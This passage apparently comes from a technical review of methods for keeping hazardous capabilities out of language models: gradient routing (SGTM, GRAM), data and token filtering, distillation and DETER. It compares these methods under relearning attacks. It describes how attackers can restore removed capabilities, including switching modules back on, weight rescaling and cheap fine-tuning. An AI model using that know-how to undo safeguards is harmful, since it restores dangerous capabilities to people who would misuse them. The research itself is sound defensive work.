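Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at the activations of the ordinary neurons. This stops the incoming weights of those neurons from learning from forget data. The outgoing weights still learn from it, because the error signal reaches them before it reaches the mask. The mask also weakens the error signal on its way to earlier layers, which disturbs their training. In SGTM (selective gradient masking), Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then set those of the ordinary weights to zero just before the update.

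Their largest model has 254 million parameters. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each of its 16 blocks, which comes to about 4.2 million weights, less than 2% of the model. They treated each batch according to its label.

| Batch | When the model runs | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
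| Unlabelled data | All weights are active | All of them |
| Labelled retain data | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the ordinary ones |

The developer masks the reserved weights on retain batches so that the ordinary weights learn to work without them, and deleting them later does less damage. Masking also makes the reserved weights' gradients zero, so they don't learn from these batches. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

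Shilov and colleagues first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. To imitate a faulty classifier, they moved some of the Spanish stories to the unlabelled data. They then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data}}.$$

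With a fifth of the Spanish data unlabelled, SGTM's model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the zeroing, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage, which is the second count divided by the first, was 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

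These figures may be too favourable. Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the logits for this measurement, so a superficially high loss on Spanish would make the leakage look smaller. The token embeddings were also trained on both languages and stayed in the model. A relearning test on Spanish would show how much the embeddings help, but Shilov and colleagues ran that test only on biology.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. In a model trained with perfect labels, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did, even with no masking. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the ordinary weights. If little Spanish leaks into those weights, update size can't fully explain it, and they suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

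### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget set. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one topic label, so many articles labelled as something else also contained biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

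They express the losses as compute penalties. A 38% penalty means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

| | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Penalty on related subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Fine-tuning steps to regain the original biology loss | 350 | 325 | 350 |

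The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute they saved was used to train on more of the general text. SGTM's penalty there comes from the masking (elsewhere in the paper it is 6%). The 99% for biology is the least certain figure because it lies beyond the range of the fitted curve.

Each fine-tuning step used about 260,000 tokens of biology and an equal amount of other text. The model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps to regain the capability. SGTM matched the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of related subjects. This makes it attractive when a capability is mixed into text that the developer wants to keep.

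General damage probably doesn't explain why the SGTM model relearned slowly, since an undertrained weak-filter model with about the same general loss needed about as many steps as a fully trained one. But the SGTM model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the method had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

The model was also poor at biology before the zeroing, with a penalty of 85%. The reserved weights had evidently learned little biology, so this experiment is closer to preventing a capability than to removing one. A version with 256 reserved neurons per block and looser masking had a penalty of 30% before the zeroing and 88% after it. That version would be more useful to a developer who wanted to offer a full model to some customers and a restricted one to others, but there is no relearning test of it.

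### When SGTM's zeroing amounts to deletion

In the standard version of SGTM, zeroing the reserved part should have the same effect as deleting it. The method splits both MLP matrices, so each reserved neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias all become zero, and the neuron stays dead in ordinary fine-tuning. The MLP's output bias remains but can't revive the neuron. A reserved attention head also stays dead, because it loses its queries, keys and values and its part of the output matrix.

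The biology attack fine-tuned all the weights directly, so the reserved part should have stayed at zero if the optimizer started without stored averages. In that case, the 350 steps measure how quickly the rest of the network learned biology, and deleting the reserved part instead of zeroing it would have given the same result. Deletion is still safer for a released model because SGTM uses ordinary MLPs, where low-rank adapters with the default settings could make zeroed neurons trainable again.

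The looser versions instead treat the matrix of outgoing weights as shared, so all kinds of data update it and the developer keeps it after training. Zeroing then sets each reserved neuron's incoming weights to zero but leaves its trained outgoing weights in place. With a smooth activation function, the incoming weights start growing at the next update, and the neuron still has the output direction it learned from the forget data. The version with the 30% penalty has this weakness.

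So does a version that resembles memorization sinks, a 2025 method from Ghosal and colleagues for confining memorized examples to removable MLP neurons. In the biology test, that version also forgot less than either filter at the same level of general performance. Developers who use these versions should also delete the reserved neurons or zero their outgoing weights. Neither step changes the outputs.

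### GRAM's separate modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, keeps the removable parts separate from the start. Beside each MLP, Roland and colleagues place a small extra MLP, or module, for each capability that they may want to remove. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main MLP, $E_i$ is the module for capability $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 640 neurons per layer, compared with 6,400 in the main MLP. The four domains together supplied 1% as many tokens as the general text.

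On a batch from one of these domains, the main network and the matching module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the main network learns from only a random half of such batches. On a batch of general text, the main network runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs, so that the main network learns to work with or without modules.

The main network therefore also trains on the forget data. GRAM sampled the domain texts three or four times as often as ordinary training would, so the main network was trained on 1.5 to 2 times as many batches of virology or Lisp as an ordinary model. Absorption probably explains why it still learned so little about these domains. The module was active on all of those batches and could take up most of what there was to learn, like the reserved neuron in the toy model.

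In a small model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the share of domain batches that update the main network from none to all. Raising the share improved performance on the other stories but weakened protection against relearning. The compute ratio on the other stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, while the ratio on removed topics after relearning rose from 0.78 to 0.97, which left almost no protection.

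### GRAM compared with filtering, adapters and MaxEnt

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several alternatives. One was to train a model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a low-rank adapter for each domain. Deleting an adapter that contains a capability removes the capability, and deleting all of them leaves exactly a filtered model. This makes removal simple if the labels are complete. In BLADE and the method of Fu and colleagues, by contrast, the adapter hides a capability, so deleting it brings the capability back. Another alternative, MaxEnt, fine-tunes a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget data.

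The table gives the compute ratios for the children's stories, where four of the 48 topics were removable. The attack used 75 updates on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
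| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The adapters' apparent advantage in resisting relearning is mostly general weakness, as their model was also worse on the other stories. Dividing the last column by the first gives 0.91 for both GRAM and filtering, and 0.92 for the adapters. The attack almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. DEMix did badly at everything, probably because each of its small MLPs had to learn basic language from its own share of the data.

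The results for the 800-million-parameter model were similar. GRAM and the adapters came close to filtering before and after the attack, while relearning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. Filtering required five training runs to produce five combinations of capabilities, while GRAM required one run to produce 16, because each of its four modules can be switched on or off. GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same when all four modules were on, but performance fell in every domain when all four adapters were active.

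The training rule seems to matter more than the shape of the removable part. The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters, or when they trained small MLPs instead of adapters on top of a frozen filtered model.

Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels missing. Filtering and the adapters had to treat the unlabelled data as general text, while GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled batches and trained them together with the main network. The compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. On general text it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. GRAM's advantage here is much larger than the one Cloud and colleagues found, and it is the best evidence so far that absorption is useful in practice. However, these ratios were measured before any relearning.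 The main network may have learned some of the unlabelled virology in a form that fine-tuning could quickly make useful, and only a relearning test would show whether it did.

### Larger models against the same small attack

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed domains fell for filtering, GRAM and the adapters. The researchers' explanation is that a small model gets most of its skill in any domain from general language, while a large one gains more from specialised text and so loses more without it.

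Larger models also resisted relearning better, partly because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per domain. That was about a fifth of the domain's training text for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and expect a much larger attack to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. They also fixed the attack's learning rate at a quarter of the peak rate in pretraining, so a search over learning rates might have found a faster attack.

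The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also used a different way of combining gradients within a batch, which made its virology score unusually high. The results are encouraging for GRAM at this scale, but they provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### A switched-off module still works

GRAM normally turns a module off by multiplying its output by zero. Roland and colleagues tried values in between:

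$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + t\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

As $t$ increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily from its switched-off level to about 0.98. Performance on general text stayed the same, and the model needed no further training.

This helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, because one set of weights can serve customers with different permissions. But anyone who obtains the file can set $t$ to 1 and recover the capability immediately. Roland and colleagues suggest ablating the dangerous modules before releasing a model openly. The developer has to delete them from the file. Zeroing only a module's output matrix would give little protection, since that matrix would start to regrow at the first training update. Deletion is easy in GRAM because each module has its own matrices, so the rest of the network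 keeps its shape.

The modules must have stayed off during the relearning tests too. If an attacker could have turned them on, the ratios on the removed domains would have been close to 1 before any fine-tuning. A module multiplied by zero receives no gradient, so the tests show how a model would behave after deletion, but not what would happen if a developer released the file with the modules still in it.

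### Proxy subjects and entangled capabilities

SGTM and GRAM have been tested only on stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as Spanish, Wikipedia biology and published virology papers, and always by measuring the loss on text. Shilov and colleagues point out that their models are too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. A model with a high loss on virology papers may still help with a particular dangerous task, and one with a low loss may be unable to. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would preserve the separation between modules.

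A harder problem is that a dangerous capability may depend on the same knowledge as a harmless one. Cloud and colleagues found an extreme case in networks that compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained one network only on the digits 5 to 9. A new decoder could reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 from its codes just as accurately, although the network had never seen them, because the same strokes make up all the digits. Even perfect filtering would therefore not have removed the capability. Gradient routing confined the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code, but only when combined with a strong penalty that kept the codes sparse. Perfect filtering may also fail for a model that learns enough general biology to work out what the deleted modules contained.

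## Leaving the capability out: filtered data, suppression during pretraining and distillation into fresh weights

SGTM and GRAM let part of the network learn a capability so that the developer can delete that part later. A simpler option is to leave the relevant data out of pretraining. The model then never learns the capability, so the developer has no weights to find, mask or delete. An attacker has to teach the model the capability for the first time, though related knowledge from the remaining text can help.

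### Filtering the data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches the training documents for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these keywords to need further checking, so the filter keeps them. A small classifier then screens the rest and removes those it rates as relevant to biological threats. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

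The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the keywords flag. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, including a lot of harmless science, but the models' scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

The biology questions in WMDP are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test that hides the choices from the model and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on this second test.

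For the relearning attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 updates, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as would be expected if they had no hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover. The attack used a learning rate of 0.00002, and the researchers warn that a different attack might well be more effective.

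O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information as well as filtering. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. The models relearned slightly more slowly, but their scores before the attack often went up. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

### Information in the prompt

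A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it usefully complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

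O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text may not need a model to explain it. This is more reassuring for single facts than for tasks that require combining many papers. A company that keeps its weights private can even benefit from the weakness, because it can supply restricted documents to trusted users and withhold them from everyone else.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can learn to be abusive from almost any text.

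### What recovery costs

Ten thousand updates is a lot compared with the handful that undo most unlearning methods, but it is not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anybody who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The need for data gives less protection if already published text is enough for an attacker.

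Maiwald and colleagues directly measured how hard it is to recover the missing capability in protein models, which are transformers that learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's amino-acid sequence. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made a greater difference to the larger models, because performance on viral proteins improved faster with size in the unfiltered models. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

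Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. The table gives the compute needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The token counts are estimates based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Compute to recover (10¹⁸ operations) | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.3–0.5 billion |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 1.1–1.2 billion |
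| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.8–1.3 billion |

The largest model cost between $47 and $79 to restore. Above 650 million parameters, the cost seems to rise mainly because each token takes more computation, not because the model needs more tokens. If so, the attacker pays only the usual extra cost of training a larger model, and filtering doesn't make larger models harder to teach.

### Filtering single tokens

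Document filters keep or remove whole texts, but a text on one subject often contains a few sentences on another. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that removed every page with a French phrase would also remove a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, most of which respond to a recognisable topic. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a much smaller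 classifier on these labels and ran it on the full training set.

They used the labels in two ways, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model still reads them as context for later words, so it can learn something about what they mean. Removal prevents this learning by replacing each medical token with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

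With token removal, the largest model's loss on medical text was what an unfiltered model would reach with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, it was what an unfiltered model would reach with about 30 times less. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because compute for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, and the smallest model would have used only about 870 times less than the largest. Still, the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

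The advantage persisted under fine-tuning. Compared with unlearning with RMU, the largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. The higher figure for removal than for masking fits the idea that a model learns even from words it reads but isn't trained to predict.

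A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse such questions, the one trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it hardly ever refused other requests. The document-filtered model refused both kinds of request at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it has not.

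Even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful, since a large model can learn general skills from the remaining data. However, every model trained on data filtered this way did somewhat worse overall. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a capability from the few examples that a filter misses.

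### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists. For such a model, Lee and colleagues found a method that needs only a small set of labelled examples, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in their tests. Their method has three steps:

1. Unlearn: suppress the capability with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Noise: make a copy of the teacher, the student, and partly or completely randomize its weights.
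3. Distil: train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text.

In the second step, the student's weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of fresh random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of each old weight to discard and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a random draw of 0.30 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.30 = 0.218$. If both are 1, the student is a new random network.

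The distillation loss for each token is

$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

summed over all possible next tokens $v$. On English text, the teacher's probabilities are informative and the student learns English from them. On Korean text, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so the student learns to be equally uncertain. The teacher may have plenty of Korean left in its weights, but a fully random student only ever receives the teacher's outputs.

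Resetting only part of a network leaves the other neurons and heads with the values they had when the model knew Korean, and an attacker can build on them to restore the language. Resetting every weight removes those values too, but the developer then has to rebuild everything they want to keep. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, students that started from fully random weights relearned Korean or multiplication far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

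A distilled student can only be as good as its teacher's behaviour. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher got 62% of the problems it was meant to retain right and 6.8% of those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Distilling the RMU teacher gave clearly less protection.

Lee and colleagues trained each student until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had seen all the pretraining data once. Smaller values of $\alpha$, which add less noise, saved compute but gave less resistance to relearning. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 before it helped. The strongest settings matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the training steps of a new pretraining run. Each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds about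 a third to the step's compute, so the total is closer to 80–107% of the compute of a new run.

The size of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and even $\beta = 0$, which only shrinks the weights, worked. This is surprising because shrinking keeps the signs of the old weights, so it should be a weak form of removal. It probably works because it damages the network enough to require a long repair, which rebuilds only what the teacher displays.

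The method did less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, resistance to relearning improved, but accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by about 5 points, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Their distillation used only 0.015% as much text as Google's pretraining, which may be too little to repair the damage. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could avoid most of the extra computation by applying unlearning to the large model first.

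### Pushing against a subject throughout pretraining

DETER combines data filtering with suppression during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary updates, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents, normally at five times the current learning rate. The ordinary updates after each ascent step repair most of the damage to the model's other capabilities.

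The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's PubMed loss. RMU was applied to the filtered model in this test, so its column shows the combined effect of filtering and unlearning.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
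| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER multiplied the attacker's work by 20, even though Glarou and Jaggi had reduced the suppression from five times the learning rate to three. The timing of the gradient ascent seems essential. When they applied it on the same documents to the finished 521-million-parameter model, with a penalty to protect its general abilities, the attacker needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as many when the ascent steps took place during pretraining.

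At 40,960 tokens per update, 2.09 million tokens is only 51 updates. It is also only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, while the smallest model needed about 0.017% of its own. Under DETER, the attacker therefore needed more tokens for larger models, but not a larger share of the pretraining data.

When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still answered medical questions less accurately than the filtered one. But by then the model trained with token removal was about as inaccurate as the suppressed one, so DETER's advantage over token removal may be temporary on actual questions.

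Glarou and Jaggi also varied when the suppression began. They kept the number of ascent steps the same, so a later start meant more frequent steps.

| Parameters | From the beginning | After 20% of pretraining | After 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | not tested | 16.01 |

The numbers are multiples of the tokens needed after filtering alone. Starting late gave the most resistance at every size. Closer spacing of the steps doesn't explain this, because equally frequent steps from the beginning gave only 2.77 at the smallest size. In the largest of these models, the late start also damaged biology more, raising the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for the early start. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow, but the evidence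 for a trend in resistance is thin. The early start achieved 83%, 60% and 85% of the late start's resistance at the three sizes.

Suppression adds about 2% to the computing needed for pretraining. It raises memory use by a third to a half, because it needs its own set of optimizer averages. The billion-parameter model's loss was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's on general text and 0.59 higher on biology questions. The increase on biology questions was 0.44 after filtering alone and 1.01 after token removal. All these results come from a single pretraining run at each setting, with medicine as the only subject.

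### Slower than a model that never learned

A model whose knowledge of a subject has been suppressed can be harder to teach than one that never learned the subject, so a never-trained control does not mark the upper limit of resistance. The model suppressed with DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one, which had seen very few medical documents.

The suppressed model was trained on more medical text than the filtered one, although in the opposite direction, so its weights probably contain more information about medicine. The attacker's delay must therefore come from the position of the weights and how they respond to further updates. The model's high starting loss alone can't explain the delay, because RMU also raised the PubMed loss by several points and the attack undid that almost immediately.

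Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the information in a model's weights doesn't determine how fast it learns. They construct a model with intact features and a last layer of zeros. Its output is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the right answers, but in one special case a single update restores them. A neuron with zeroed outgoing weights is in the same situation.

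They also changed the learning speed of real models without changing their outputs. In the one-neuron network from earlier, weights of 6 and 1 give the same output as weights of 2 and 3, but make the derivative for the outgoing weight three times as large. Some pairs of matrices in a transformer can be rescaled in the same way. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling a pair has the same effect as giving its two matrices different learning rates.

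Rosati and colleagues tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, with 293 updates on WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

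They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own. The results on the withheld questions don't support so strong a claim. A model can raise its score on the training questions by memorising them. On the withheld ones, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered model, although with three runs each the difference could be chance. A fair comparison would also give the unfiltered model whichever scaling makes it learn fastest. But the experiment shows that a slow recovery can be partly due to how the weights are scaled, which an attacker can change in a moment.

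DETER needs the same test, because Glarou and Jaggi searched for the best learning rate for each model but applied that rate to all the weights in their main attack. If a rescaled model recovered after 0.1 million tokens, the extra resistance would protect only against attackers who hadn't thought of rescaling. An attacker can also start from another open model of similar quality, which limits the practical value of any such method.

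### Why filtering costs 0.1 million tokens in one test and 90 million in another

Four tests of filtered models have given very different token counts.

| Test | Filtered model | Attack text | Target | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, web text | PubMed papers | PubMed loss of an unfiltered model | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, Wikipedia | Biology articles and other articles | Biology loss of an unfiltered model | 85–92 million (biology only) |
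| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, web text | Documents on hazardous biology | Accuracy on WMDP questions | Up to 305 million (the whole budget) |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | Viral proteins | Viral-protein loss of an unfiltered model | About 0.8–1.3 billion |

The defence is essentially the same in each row, so most of the ten-thousandfold range must come from how the researchers set up their tests.

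Much of the difference between the first two comes from the target. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, and its loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 lower than the filtered model's. Learning the style of the papers can close much of that gap. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, or 3.7% of its data. The filtered models needed 62–67% as much biology text as the unfiltered model's training data contained to catch up, about what one would expect from learning a subject properly.

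The training settings widen the gap further. Each update in the SGTM test used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice as many as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total. Their model needed about 2.5 updates and the SGTM test took 325 to 350, a ratio of roughly 130, compared with 850 when counted in tokens. Half of the text in the SGTM attack was not about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi trained only on medical papers, with a tuned learning rate. Their model was also four times as large, and larger models usually learn more from each token.

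The raw counts, 92 million tokens for SGTM and 2.09 million for DETER, therefore don't show that SGTM is 44 times as resistant. Nor can DETER be called 20 times better than SGTM on the grounds that, in separate experiments, SGTM roughly equalled filtering and DETER was 20 times better than filtering. Ratios within one experiment are more informative than raw counts, but they also depend on the set-up. Token removal was about nine times as resistant as document filtering for Rathi and Radford, and about twice as resistant for Glarou and Jaggi, whose document filter discarded so much text that it left less for token removal to improve on.

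The name RMU can also cover different treatments. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a model trained on all the data, and it recovered about seven times as fast as a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, and it recovered more slowly than the filtered model alone. The two results are compatible. Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison with SGTM to future work. Nobody can say which method is harder to undo until someone runs both on the same data, with the same target and a tuned attack.
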